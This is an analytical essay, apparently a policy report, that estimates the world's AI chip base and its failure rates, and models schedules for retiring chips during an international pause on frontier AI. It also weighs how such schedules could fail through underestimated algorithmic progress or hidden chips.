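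Epoch AI's count leaves out gaming cards, which some AI developers use, as well as chips for self-driving cars and those from smaller makers. Its records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. The missing early years hardly matter, because in an older Epoch AI series all the Nvidia AI chips in use at the end of 2021 total about 3.3 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 330,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6% of the projected base.

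Epoch AI also doesn't subtract chips that have failed or been scrapped. If 9% of chips failed every year, about 9% of the computing power ever sold would already be gone, and the base at the end of 2026 would be 47 million H100-equivalents rather than 52 million. The loss is small because most chips have had little time to fail.

### How old the chips are

Because the base grows 2.6-fold a year, about 62% of its computing power is less than a year old. More generally, the share older than a years is

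2.6^(−a)

This gives 15% for chips over two years old and 6% for those over three. The table compares the formula with Epoch AI's yearly sales estimates, assuming a total of 52 million at the end of 2026.

| Age at the end of 2026 | Share, by the formula | Share, from yearly sales | Million H100-equivalents, from yearly sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 62% | 62% | 32 |
| 1 to 2 years | 24% | 25% | 13.1 |
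| 2 to 3 years | 9% | 10% | 5.3 |
| Over 3 years | 6% | 3% | 1.6 |

The real base is slightly younger than the formula implies, because sales grew unusually fast in 2023.

Retiring every chip more than three years old would remove at most 6% of the computing power, enough to offset an efficiency gain of only about 6% a year. Governments might prefer to start with the oldest chips, since their owners would object least. If they did, removing the five-sixths that g = 6 requires in the first year would mean retiring every chip more than ten weeks old. At g = 3, the cut-off would be about five months.

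### How often chips fail

The most widely quoted failure rate comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, its largest model in 2024. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports that the run used 16,384 H100s and was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Faults in the chips or the links between them caused 148 of these interruptions, and faults in the chips' memory caused another 72. Together, these 220 faults equal 1.34% of the number of chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year.

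The death rate of chips in Meta's cluster was probably below 9%, because that figure counts every fault as the loss of a different chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so one error anywhere can stop the whole job. Sometimes the chip is dead, but sometimes a restart clears the error or a technician replaces a faulty connection, and the chip can be used again. One faulty chip can also cause several interruptions.

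The long-run rate could also be higher, because a 54-day run on fairly new chips is weak evidence of how often they fail in their fourth or fifth year. Shilov extends the 9% annual rate to a 27% loss over three years (25% if the rate applies only to the chips still working each year) and thinks failures probably become more common after the first year.

The same article is the source of a much more pessimistic claim, that chips in heavy use last one to two years, or three at most. An anonymous investor on social media attributed it to an unnamed person described as a principal architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Shilov could not verify who the person was. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, suggests that the quote came from a service that pays industry insiders by the hour for interviews, which rewards them for sounding confident. Others have since repeated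 the claim. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* says that technical analyses have converged on one to three years, but its evidence for physical wear is the same anonymous remark.

Meta's figures don't fit the claim well. If half of all chips died within two years, at a steady rate, a cluster of 16,384 would lose about 820 in 54 days. Meta recorded only 220 chip and memory faults of any kind. The claim could still be true if chips wear out suddenly in their second or third year, but older chips have not generally done that.

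Google has said that some of its TPUs were still running at full utilisation after eight years. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020. Amazon's cloud business was still renting it out in February 2026, and its chief executive said the business had never retired an A100 server. Goedecke, who collected these examples, points out that Amazon may have replaced failed chips from a stock of spares. The examples show that chips can last six or eight years, but not how many do.

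Forecasting how many chips will fail requires survival data, collected by tracking a large group of chips from installation to failure. Goedecke describes a study that did this for Titan, a US government supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 with Nvidia processors. Each cabinet held three stacked cages, with cold air entering at the bottom. In the lowest and coolest cage, more than 95% of the processors survived three years. After six years, more than 90% of those in the cage's coolest positions were still working, as were more than 60% in its warmest.

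These figures imply average losses of less than 2% a year in the coolest positions and up to about 8% in the warmest. Losses were higher in the upper cages. Newer chips draw much more power than Titan's and may run under more stress, so they could fail sooner. Companies have not run large AI data centres long enough to publish a similar six-year record for the H100. Epoch AI assumes a typical chip life of three to six years when deciding how far back its sales records need to go. The evidence on physical failure fits a life at the upper end of that range or longer.

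### Why owners stop using chips that still work

Many estimates of how long chips last describe their accounting life, which is the number of years over which the owner spreads the purchase cost in its financial reports. The chips don't stop working when this period ends. Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, says that large technology companies use five or six years. In one of Kshirsagar's examples, Microsoft spends about $40 billion on computing hardware, and the reported cost is about $13 billion a year if spread over three years or about $6.5 billion a year if spread over six.

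Companies also stop using older chips for the largest training runs. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip design's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest. For the five newest designs with complete records, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. After that, companies used newer designs for their biggest projects but could still use the old chips for smaller models, experiments and customers' requests.

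The third reason is economic obsolescence, when an owner can make more money by replacing a working chip than by keeping it. Whether replacement pays depends heavily on electricity. Epoch AI reports that a B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as an A100, so an owner whose data centre can't get more power could roughly triple its output by swapping old chips for new ones. The US government shut down the Titan supercomputer for much the same reason. Titan could have kept running, but the same money and maintenance effort produced more computation on its successor, Summit.

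Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that the H100 will soon be uneconomical to run. The rent for an H100 fell from more than $8 an hour to about $2.10 by December 2025, when an A100 cost $1.35. On this view, those prices barely cover the cost of running the chips. But an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including overheads, which costs 14 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, far less than the rent. Even with staff, buildings and repairs added, the rent could probably fall a long way before owners would switch the chip off. Epoch AI reports that rental prices for AI chips instead rose by about 30% in 2026.

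The argument is stronger when owners can replace an old chip with a better one. If production halts, there is no B200 to buy, so nobody gains by removing an A100, and customers who need more computing power have to use existing chips. Rental prices would probably rise, and owners could then afford repairs that aren't worthwhile today. They could also use parts from broken machines to keep others running.

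Growth in the total stock of chips can make old chips seem to disappear faster than they do. At the start of 2020, the Volta generation provided 96% of the computing power of Nvidia's AI chips. By the end of 2024 its share was 2%, but Epoch AI's estimate of Volta's own computing power had fallen by only about a quarter from its peak. Volta's share fell mostly because newer chips kept arriving, and they would stop arriving if the factories closed.

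A pause might also make chips last longer physically. Shilov's anonymous source says that lower utilisation extends a chip's life, and the Titan data show how much cooling matters. If a ban on large training runs meant some chips were used less, they would run cooler. About a fifth of the chips sold may not have been installed when the pause began, and those would not have started to wear out.

### What happens without an order

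Suppose the factories close, nobody orders any retirement, and every chip stops working exactly five years after its sale. After t years, the chips that have died are those that were more than 5 − t years old on the first day. The share lost is therefore

2.6^(−(5−t))

After three years, 15% of the base has been lost, because only chips that were more than two years old at the start of the pause have reached the five-year limit. After four years, the loss is 38%. The remaining 62% was less than a year old when production stopped, so it fails in the fifth year.

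| Years since factories closed | Base left | Effective compute at g = 2 | At g = 3 | At g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2.0 times the start | 2.9 times | 5.9 times |
| 2 | 94% | 3.8 | 8.5 | 34 |
| 3 | 85% | 6.8 | 23 | 180 |
| 4 | 62% | 9.8 | 50 | 800 |
| 5 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At g = 3, effective compute peaks at about 55 times its starting level after four years and four months. It then falls quickly but stays above its starting level until less than two days before the last chip fails. For nearly the whole five years, a developer who broke the pause would have more effective compute than on the first day.

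These figures assume that research continues at its usual speed. If ideas get harder to find, as in the earlier examples of a freeze (β = 1 and β = 1/3), methods that start improving at g = 6 become 8 to 39 times as efficient in four years, rather than 1,300. After chip losses, effective compute would still be 5 to 24 times its starting level.

Closing the factories helps a great deal. If the base kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be about 46 times larger after four years instead of 38% smaller.

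### When lifetimes vary

Real chips don't all last the same length of time. If their lifetimes are spread evenly between three and seven years, so that the average is still five, losses begin sooner. About a quarter of the base is gone after three years and half after four, compared with 15% and 38% when every chip lasts exactly five years.

The spread also leaves some chips running for two more years, and this matters more than the early losses. At g = 3, the 28% of the base that remains after five years runs methods 243 times as efficient as those on the first day. Effective compute peaks after five and a half years at about 75 times its starting level, which is higher and later than before. It stays above its starting level until about three weeks before the end of the seventh year.

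The next table compares these cases with two others at g = 3. One applies the 9% failure rate from Meta's run equally to new and old chips. The other assumes the anonymous claim is true and spreads lifetimes evenly between one and three years.

| Lifetimes | Effective compute after 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 years | 23 times the start | 50 times | 0 | 55 times |
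| Evenly spread from 3 to 7 years | 20 | 41 | 68 | 75 times |
| 9% fail every year | 20 | 56 | 150 | keeps rising |
| Evenly spread from 1 to 3 years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 times |

If 9% of the remaining chips failed each year, it would take more than seven years to lose half of them. By the rule for partial retirement, effective compute would keep growing as long as algorithms improved by more than about 10% a year.

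If the anonymous claim in the last row were true, effective compute at g = 3 would roughly double in the first 18 months, then be back at its starting level after about two and a half years. Waiting would limit the overhang fairly well in that case, although every AI chip in the world would have failed by the end of the third year. At g = 6, effective compute would still rise nearly eightfold before it fell. The survival data from Titan and the A100s still in service make such short lives unlikely.

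The lifetime assumptions affect the later years much more than the first. In the three longer-lived cases, natural losses remove about 2% to 9% of the base in the first year, but the base would have to shrink by 83% at g = 6 and by 50% even at g = 2. Governments would therefore have to achieve nearly all of the first year's reduction by retiring chips that still work.

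## Drawing up a retirement schedule and testing whether it can be carried out

In the first year of a pause beginning on 1 January 2027, governments would have to retire about 24 million H100-equivalents if algorithmic efficiency doubles annually (g = 2), 42 million if it grows sixfold, and 49 million if it grows 20-fold. Companies bought about 32 million in 2026. After the first year, the number to retire falls by a factor of g every year.

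### Five years of removals

The schedule starts from the projected 52 million H100-equivalents and assumes that the factories have closed. Epoch AI's records suggest that makers had sold about 22 million chips by the end of 2025. If the chips sold in 2026 average two H100-equivalents each, they add another 16 million chips, for a total of 38 million. The average was 1.4 in the third quarter of 2025, which would raise the total to 44 million. Epoch AI's figures for Google's chips a year later work out at 2.5 each, which would lower it to 35 million.

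Some chips will fail on their own, and governments will have to order the retirement of the rest. The table assumes that 5% of the chips still in use fail each year, which is near the middle of the earlier estimates. The base shrinks at a continuous rate of ln g a year, and failures contribute −ln 0.95, or 0.051, to that rate. Failures therefore make up 0.051 / ln g of all removals, which is 7.4% at g = 2, 2.9% at g = 6 and 1.7% at g = 20.

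| g | Year | H100-equivalents retired by order | Per day | Chips retired by order | Per day | Power freed | H100-equivalents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 24 million | 66,000 | 18 million | 48,000 | 29 GW | 26 million |
| 2 | 2 | 12 million | 33,000 | 8.8 million | 24,000 | 15 GW | 13 million |
| 2 | 3 | 6.0 million | 16,500 | 4.4 million | 12,000 | 7 GW | 6.5 million |
| 2 | 4 | 3.0 million | 8,200 | 2.2 million | 6,000 | 3.6 GW | 3.3 million |
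| 2 | 5 | 1.5 million | 4,100 | 1.1 million | 3,000 | 1.8 GW | 1.6 million |
| 6 | 1 | 42 million | 115,000 | 31 million | 84,000 | 48 GW | 8.7 million |
| 6 | 2 | 7.0 million | 19,000 | 5.1 million | 14,000 | 8 GW | 1.4 million |
| 6 | 3 | 1.2 million | 3,200 | 850,000 | 2,300 | 1.3 GW | 240,000 |
| 6 | 4 | 195,000 | 530 | 140,000 | 390 | 220 MW | 40,000 |
| 6 | 5 | 32,000 | 89 | 24,000 | 65 | 37 MW | 6,700 |
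| 20 | 1 | 49 million | 133,000 | 35 million | 97,000 | 55 GW | 2.6 million |
| 20 | 2 | 2.4 million | 6,700 | 1.8 million | 4,900 | 2.8 GW | 130,000 |
| 20 | 3 | 121,000 | 330 | 89,000 | 240 | 140 MW | 6,500 |
| 20 | 4 | 6,100 | 17 | 4,400 | 12 | 7 MW | 325 |
| 20 | 5 | 300 | under 1 | 220 | under 1 | 0.3 MW | 16 |

The daily figures are averages over each year. At g = 6, the authorities would have to retire about 248,000 H100-equivalents (181,000 chips) on the first day, and about a sixth as many per day by the end of the year. They would have to retire 31 million of the first year's 43 million H100-equivalents in the first six months.

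The power figures cover failed chips as well as retired ones, and include servers, networking and cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* equates 10 gigawatts with about twice New York City's average consumption, so 48 gigawatts is nearly ten times that average. The actual power saving would be smaller, because these are maximum ratings and about a fifth of the chips were not yet running.

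The later rows are much less certain than the first. If research slows as chips are removed, as in the earlier model with a = 0.4, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents could remain after five years at g = 6, rather than 6,700. Governments could set the first year's removals in advance, but would have to recalculate later years' removals from measured progress.

### Newest or oldest chips first

At g = 6, the order of removal changes how many chips workers have to handle.

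| Order | Chips leaving in the first year | Chips left |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 25 million | 13 million, nearly all sold before 2025 |
| All ages in proportion | 32 million | 6 million |
| Oldest first | 34 million | 4 million, all sold in the last ten weeks of 2026 |

Owners would probably prefer to give up their oldest chips first, but at this rate doing so would absurdly remove every chip running when the pause begins. If installation takes three months, about 10 million of the 52 million H100-equivalents are still waiting to be installed at that point, and the schedule allows only 8.7 million to remain after a year. Data centres would have to strip out all their hardware and replace it with chips that had been waiting to be installed.

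Starting with the newest chips avoids this. The first chips removed would come from warehouses and loading docks, which hold enough to meet the schedule for about six weeks at g = 6 and nearly four months at g = 2. This order would also remove the chips that are best at running agents, whose capacity is understated when measured in H100-equivalents. In the Nvidia post *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Koparkar (2026) reports that Vera Rubin systems do up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the previous generation. That is the manufacturer's best-case figure, but even a much smaller advantage would matter.

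The chips left behind would still be useful. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) cites analysts at Alpine Macro who say better software has made Nvidia's A100 two to three times as fast as when it was new. They also say that a larger number of old chips can often replace newer ones for answering users' requests.

Removing the newest chips first would raise running costs and make service worse. Based on the ratings in Epoch AI's records, the remaining old chips would use about 50% more power than new ones for the same computation. They would probably also fail sooner. Removing the newest chips first is still the better choice if the main aim is to limit what someone could do by breaking the pause.

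### Largest sites first, or all owners in proportion

Inspectors could start soonest at the largest sites, which are also where someone could most easily carry out a huge training run. By September 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 86 data centres that held an estimated 44% of global AI compute. With the same share at the end of the year, they would hold about 23 million H100-equivalents. Removing all their chips would almost meet the first-year target at g = 2, but would achieve only a little over half of it at g = 6.

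Other figures suggest that the base could be larger than projected. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 large sites had about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27% of deployed compute. That implies a total of 44 million, whereas the growth trend gives only about 32 million sold by mid-year. The 12 million includes sites under construction, which may explain the difference. If the base is larger, the percentages in the schedule stay the same, but more chips would have to be removed.

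Taking the same share from every owner is fairer and keeps any one company from gaining an advantage over the others, but it requires governments to deal with many small owners. At g = 6 they would have to do that under any approach, because the required cut is 83% and the five largest hyperscalers owned only 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025.

Governments would need to set the same retirement percentage for each large user of chips as for each owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. If the rule applied only to owners, a cloud company that had to retire most of its chips could cut off its smaller customers and keep supplying a leading laboratory in full. Within the user and owner quotas, owners could empty their largest sites first.

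### Destroying, disabling or storing

Storage is the only choice that governments can easily reverse. If they plan for g = 6 and the true rate turns out to be 2, they can return some chips to service. But the owner, or a government that seizes the warehouse, could also put them back into service. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI. Chips stored beside an intact data centre could probably return about as quickly.

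A stored chip should count as retired only if returning it to service would take longer than inspectors and other governments need to notice and respond. Storage in a locked room on the owner's property would not meet that test, but sealed storage in another country might if the owner had also dismantled the servers, cooling and power connections at the original site.

Governments could also store chips for a fixed time and then destroy them, which would let them correct mistakes. Suppose they hold each chip for h years. After t years, the chips running and in storage together equal the number that the schedule allowed to run h years earlier, or C₀ / g^(t−h). Multiplying by the efficiency gain, gᵗ, gives the effective compute available to someone who seized all the stores:

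E = C₀ × g^h

Holding retired chips for h years before destroying them is the same as starting the whole schedule h years late. At g = 6, holding them for three months would let effective compute reach 1.6 times its starting level, and holding them for a year would let it reach six times. If governments never destroyed any, the risk would keep growing. After three years, more than 50 million H100-equivalents would be in storage or dead, and only 240,000 would still be running. Recovering half a per cent of the stored chips would then double the number running worldwide.

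Disabling can mean anything from a software lock to a hole drilled through the chip. A software lock takes effect quickly, but anyone who has the key or finds a way around the lock can reverse it just as quickly. Physical damage is close to destruction, and workers can do it on site without waiting for a recycler. Inspectors would have to check that the damaged chips were the ones on the register, not dead chips the owner had substituted.

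The best approach is probably to store chips under seal for up to three months, damage them beyond repair, and let recyclers process the remains later. Chips in storage would not count towards the target until workers had damaged them, unless the storage met the stricter test. Because of this delay, governments would have to either remove the first three months' worth of chips in advance to keep effective compute flat, or accept the 1.6-fold rise.

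### Removal compared with installation

If installation takes three months, companies installed about 26 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The table compares this with the number of running chips governments would have to retire in the first year, assuming they also take the 10 million not yet installed. All figures except the ratio are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| g | Retired by order in the first year | Of these, already running | Running chips retired, relative to installations in 2026 | Leaving in the first month |
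|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 14 | 0.5 times | 2.9 |
| 3 | 33 | 23 | 0.9 times | 4.5 |
| 6 | 42 | 32 | 1.2 times | 7.2 |
| 20 | 49 | 39 | 1.5 times | 11.5 |

Retiring two-thirds of the base, as g = 3 requires, would mean removing running chips at close to the pace companies had just installed them. Even at g = 20, the number retired over the year would be only 1.5 times the number installed. The first month would be harder. At g = 6, more than twice as many chips would have to leave service that month as companies bought per month in late 2026, which was about 3.3 million H100-equivalents.

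Removing chips should be easier than installing them. Installers need finished buildings, power and cooling, and they have to make thousands of chips work together. Chip supply also limited the pace of installation in 2026, so crews could perhaps have worked faster. But older chips are weaker, so workers would have to remove more of them for the same computing power. If companies retired running chips of all ages in proportion at g = 6, they would remove about 26 million in a year, nearly twice as many as they installed in 2026.

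Labour is unlikely to limit the pace of retirement. If each chip takes one worker an hour to remove, record and damage, retiring 84,000 chips a day at g = 6 would take about 10,500 people working eight hours a day. The first day would take about 23,000 people. Many chips also come in racks of 72, which a crew could disconnect as a unit.

Data centre operators have had little practice at removing chips on this scale, though. Epoch AI counts about 3.2 million AI chips sold in 2022 and 2023 combined. Even if operators had since removed all of them, the first-year schedule at g = 6 would require retiring that many in less than six weeks. Estimates of how fast operators could work at full scale therefore depend on extrapolation.

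The weight of the retired hardware would be manageable. If all the computing power retired by order in the first year at g = 6 were in 72-chip Blackwell racks weighing 1.5 tonnes each, there would be about 230,000 racks, weighing about 350,000 tonnes in total. Older equipment would add to the weight, but people discard tens of millions of tonnes of electronics every year. The tighter limit is probably how many chips secure recyclers can shred in a day while inspectors watch. Governments would need to measure that capacity before setting a deadline for final destruction. In the meantime, they could keep to the retirement schedule if workers damaged the chips on site.

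### The cost of the chips

The purchase prices in Epoch AI's records add up to about $303 billion for 18.1 million H100-equivalents, which suggests about $330 billion for all 20 million sold by the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2025, buyers paid about $13,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the 32 million sold in 2026 would have cost about $420 billion, or about $320 billion if chips became 30% more cost-effective, in line with the usual yearly improvement. The whole base therefore cost roughly $700 billion.

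In the first year, a proportional retirement would remove chips that cost about $350 billion at g = 2, $580 billion at g = 6 and $670 billion at g = 20. These figures may be slightly low. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia reported $264 billion in computing revenue between February 2022 and October 2025, while the prices in the sales records give about $241 billion for its chips. Chips lose value with age, so in normal times they would resell for less than they cost. In a pause, with no new chips for sale, their resale value might be higher.

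Data centres cost much more than the chips inside them. Epoch AI gives a capital cost of $35 billion for a 1.1-gigawatt site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. At the same cost per gigawatt, the 48 gigawatts freed in the first year at g = 6 would have cost about $1.5 trillion, including the chips. Other industries might reuse some of the buildings and power connections, but few need so much electricity in one place. Lenders would also lose money, because owners sometimes use AI data centres as collateral. Governments would probably have to compensate owners for at least part of these losses.

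These sums are large but comparable to the industry's spending. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. At g = 6, the chips retired in the first year would have cost about as much as seven months of spending at that rate. Closing the factories may do more economic harm than retiring the chips. Epoch AI reports a St. Louis Fed estimate that AI investment contributed almost 40% of US growth in the first three quarters of 2025.

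### Lost services

The algorithmic progress that makes it necessary to retire chips also lets fewer chips serve the same users. If the computation needed to answer a typical request falls by a factor of q a year, the chips left after one year can handle q/g times as many requests as the full stock could at the start. Based on the earlier price estimates, q is between about 3 and 10, though the top of that range is probably too high.

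| g | Chips left after one year | Requests served, no efficiency gain | q = 3 | q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 150% | 500% |
| 6 | 17% | 17% | 50% | 167% |
| 20 | 5% | 5% | 15% | 50% |

Companies could serve more customer requests by reassigning research chips. A company that used half of its computing power for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, could double every percentage in the table by using all its remaining chips to serve customers. At g = 6 and q = 3, it could then serve as many requests as before the pause.

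The Nvidia Blackwell chips that existed at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 8.6 million H100s, almost exactly what the g = 6 schedule leaves after one year. They could generate 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, or 500 million for very long ones. By comparison, Epoch AI cites an estimate that all AI providers together were processing about 5 billion tokens a second in early 2026. Most of those were probably input. If there were eight input tokens for each output token, providers were generating about 560 million output tokens a second.

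So even without efficiency gains, a base of that size could have met all of the world's demand in early 2026 if requests were short, and nearly all of it if they were long. Demand has since grown quickly. If it kept rising tenfold a year, it would have reached about 2.6 billion output tokens a second by the end of 2026. The remaining chips could still meet that demand if requests were short, but only about a fifth of it if they were long.

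Long requests are therefore the main weakness in the argument that efficiency gains will replace lost service. They come mostly from agents, which reread a growing record of their work at every step. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent tasks now dominate the traffic that AI providers handle. Koparkar cites data showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. Ordinary users could switch to smaller models, as Epoch AI expects in a shortage, but programmers who rely on agents would have to pay much more or do without, especially if the newest chips were retired first.

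The gains may also be smaller during a pause, because a strict training cap could stop companies from training small models to replace large ones. Legal limits on research would also reduce q, but they would reduce g too.

Other services, such as recommending posts and choosing ads, would gain little from more efficient language models. Epoch AI also lists biology and robotics among the uses of AI compute. At g = 6, these systems would have to run on a sixth of the chips after one year unless their own methods improved or governments gave them priority.

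If efficiency gains fully restore the capacity to serve customers, they also restore the capacity to run huge numbers of agents for cyberattacks or AI research. Governments couldn't keep services growing during a pause without letting the capacity for these uses grow too, unless inspectors could control what the models were doing.

### Which rates are realistic

At g = 2, the schedule is demanding but possible. In the first year, governments would have to retire running chips about half as fast as companies had just installed them, and could spend nearly four months on uninstalled chips before retiring any running ones. Most users would notice little if laboratories gave up research chips first. The same is roughly true up to g = 3, although at g = 3 workers would have to remove running chips nearly as fast as companies had installed them.

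At g = 6, governments would have to retire about four-fifths of the world's running AI chips within a year, along with all the uninstalled ones, and agent services would shrink drastically. Governments could probably do this only if they treated it as an emergency on the scale of a war and had registers, storage sites and inspectors ready before the first day. If chip factories kept running during a few months of preparation, the target would be much harder to reach.

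At g = 20, the schedule is impossible in practice. The first year's removals are only 14% higher than at g = 6, but half the base would have to go within 12 weeks. After a year, only 2.6 million H100-equivalents could remain, far less than the present uncertainty about how many exist. At g = 6, the same problem arises in the second year, when the limit falls to 1.4 million. The physical work gets easier each year because there are fewer chips to remove, but the count of remaining chips has to become much more accurate.

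## How a retirement schedule fails and how the failure shows

Governments could retire exactly as many chips as they planned and still let effective compute grow, so the count of retired chips would not reveal the failure. If they assume that methods triple in efficiency every year (g = 3) and the true figure is ten, effective compute reaches 37 times its starting level after three years. A single large discovery or a small stock of chips that inspectors never find could have a similar effect.

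### Planning for the wrong g

If governments underestimate algorithmic progress, effective compute is multiplied each year by the true g divided by the planned g. The last two columns of the table show what share of the remaining chips governments would have to retire at once to return effective compute to its starting level.

| Planned g | True g | Yearly growth of effective compute | Growth over three years | Extra cut if discovered after 6 months | After 1 year |
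|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 times | 8 times | 29% | 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 3.3 | 37 | 45% | 70% |
| 6 | 10 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 23% | 40% |
| 6 | 20 | 3.3 | 37 | 45% | 70% |

After the extra cut, they would also have to keep retiring chips at the faster rate. If they planned for algorithmic progress of 3x a year and it was actually 10x, then after three years 1.9 million of the original 52 million H100-equivalents would be left, when only 52,000 should be.

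A failing schedule would show in the amount of computation the best current methods need to reach a fixed test score. After six months, this amount should have fallen to 58% of its original level at g = 3 and to 32% at g = 10. After one month, the figures would be 91% and 83%, which are hard to tell apart.

Overestimating g is expensive but easier to fix than underestimating it. If governments plan for 10 and the truth is 3, they keep 5.2 million H100-equivalents after a year instead of 17.3 million. Retiring the extra 12 million costs their owners about $160 billion. Effective compute falls to 30% of its starting level, and customers get worse service than they needed to. But governments can stop retiring chips for 13 months and let better methods make up the difference. They have no equivalent remedy for an underestimate, because somebody may already have used the extra effective compute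 to train a dangerous model. It is therefore safer in the first year to plan for a g somewhat above the best estimate.

### A discovery as large as the transformer

Scher and colleagues point out that with steady progress there would be plenty of warning that an agreement was becoming unstable, but with a major innovation there might be very little. Even at g = 6, a repeat of the transformer's 7.2-fold gain would equal 13 months of ordinary progress.

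Governments could prepare by keeping the base at 1/7.2, or 14%, of what the schedule allows. Effective compute would then stay at 14% of its original level until the discovery, when it would return to 100%. To have this margin from the first day, governments would have to retire 45 million H100-equivalents, chips that cost about $600 billion. At g = 3, the ordinary schedule would remove the same chips within 22 months anyway, so in a long pause the main drawback of the margin is losing the use of them sooner.

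Nobody could retire that many chips in a day, though, since even the g = 20 schedule takes eight months. Governments would have to build the margin gradually by retiring chips faster than current progress requires. If they followed the g = 6 schedule while methods improved only threefold a year, the margin would double every year and reach 7.2 after two years and ten months.

Some of this would happen without extra effort, because long-run averages already include past jumps. If g averages 3 over ten years and one 7.2-fold discovery accounts for part of this, methods improve only about 2.5-fold in an ordinary year. A schedule built for g = 3 would then accumulate a 1.8-fold margin in three ordinary years, which would help but would not be enough to offset a 7.2-fold jump.

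The alternative to keeping a margin is to respond quickly. After one year at g = 3, a 7.2-fold jump would require removing 15 million of the remaining 17 million H100-equivalents. This would take more than three months at the schedule's first-month pace of 4.5 million a month. After three years, only 1.9 million would remain, and the same crews could respond to a jump of that size in 11 days. A margin is therefore most valuable in the first two years. Later, governments could rely more on keeping enough trained workers and inspectors ready.

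The transformer's gain grew with scale, so a new method might matter more than its gain in small tests suggests. A better warning sign would be a gain that keeps growing as test runs get larger.

Scher and colleagues also worry about approaches to AI other than deep learning, and think these would probably need far less computation. If an approach needed a hundredth as much, governments would have to retire 99% of the remaining chips to offset it. They could hardly retire that many in advance as a safety margin, so they would have to control the research instead.

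### Chips that nobody finds

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence and track nearly all the world's AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the project expects authorities to trace 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% would be hidden chips, which the authorities have not located.

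Alexander applies the 1.5% to each country's own chips. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so 1.5% of its chips would be about 0.15% of the world total. The project's median estimate is that a competent Chinese effort could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, with an 80% interval from 0.1% to 1.4%. Assuming 1.5% of the world total is therefore pessimistic, but that figure is only slightly above the interval.

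Past smuggling suggests that even 1.5% may be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3.3% of all the computing power sold by then. If the Chinese government joined a pause in good faith, it could probably find many of those chips.

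If a share h of the base stays hidden, its effective compute equals that of the whole original base when h × gᵗ = 1, or

t = ln(1/h) / ln g

| Share hidden | H100-equivalents, from a base of 52 million | Years at g = 3 | At g = 6 | At g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 260,000 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 1.5% | 780,000 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 3.3% | 1.7 million | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

From that date, governments can't hold total effective compute at its original level even if they retire every chip they know about. The danger from a single actor could come sooner. OpenAI, the largest user, had roughly a tenth of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. A single group holding 1.5% of the base would match the effective compute that a tenth of the base originally had after 1.7 years at g = 3, or ten months at g = 10.

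### Why hidden chips are worth less than their number suggests

All these dates assume that whoever holds the hidden chips has the world's best methods. A group that had to make its own discoveries would advance much more slowly. In the earlier model of research on fewer chips (a = 0.4), a group with 1.5% of the world's chips improves its methods at 19% of the normal rate. Its g falls from 6 to 1.4, and it needs nearly 13 years instead of 2.3 to match the original base.

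Alexander gives a similar timescale in *Introducing Plan A*. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden effort with 1.5% of the compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, though both the milestone and the plan's assumptions are different. The project would make all AI research public, so it has to rely on slowing the research itself. In both cases, how quickly new methods reach a hidden group may matter more than whether it has 0.5% or 1.5% of the chips.

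Scattered chips are also much worse at training large models, because they have to wait for one another's results over slow connections. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a later post on Alexander's blog, says the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. If so, a hidden stock of 780,000 would have to be split across at least 78 sites.

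Better methods would eventually overcome this handicap. If scattering made the chips a tenth as useful, they would reach a given level of effective compute 2.1 years later at g = 3, and one year later at g = 10. The handicap is also much smaller for running copies of existing models or doing small experiments, since each job needs only a few chips.

### Phones and laptops

Consumer devices set a similar floor, because the installed base doesn't include them and nobody proposes to retire them. The same blog post gives the project's estimate that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. Even a government could hardly link that many devices in secret.

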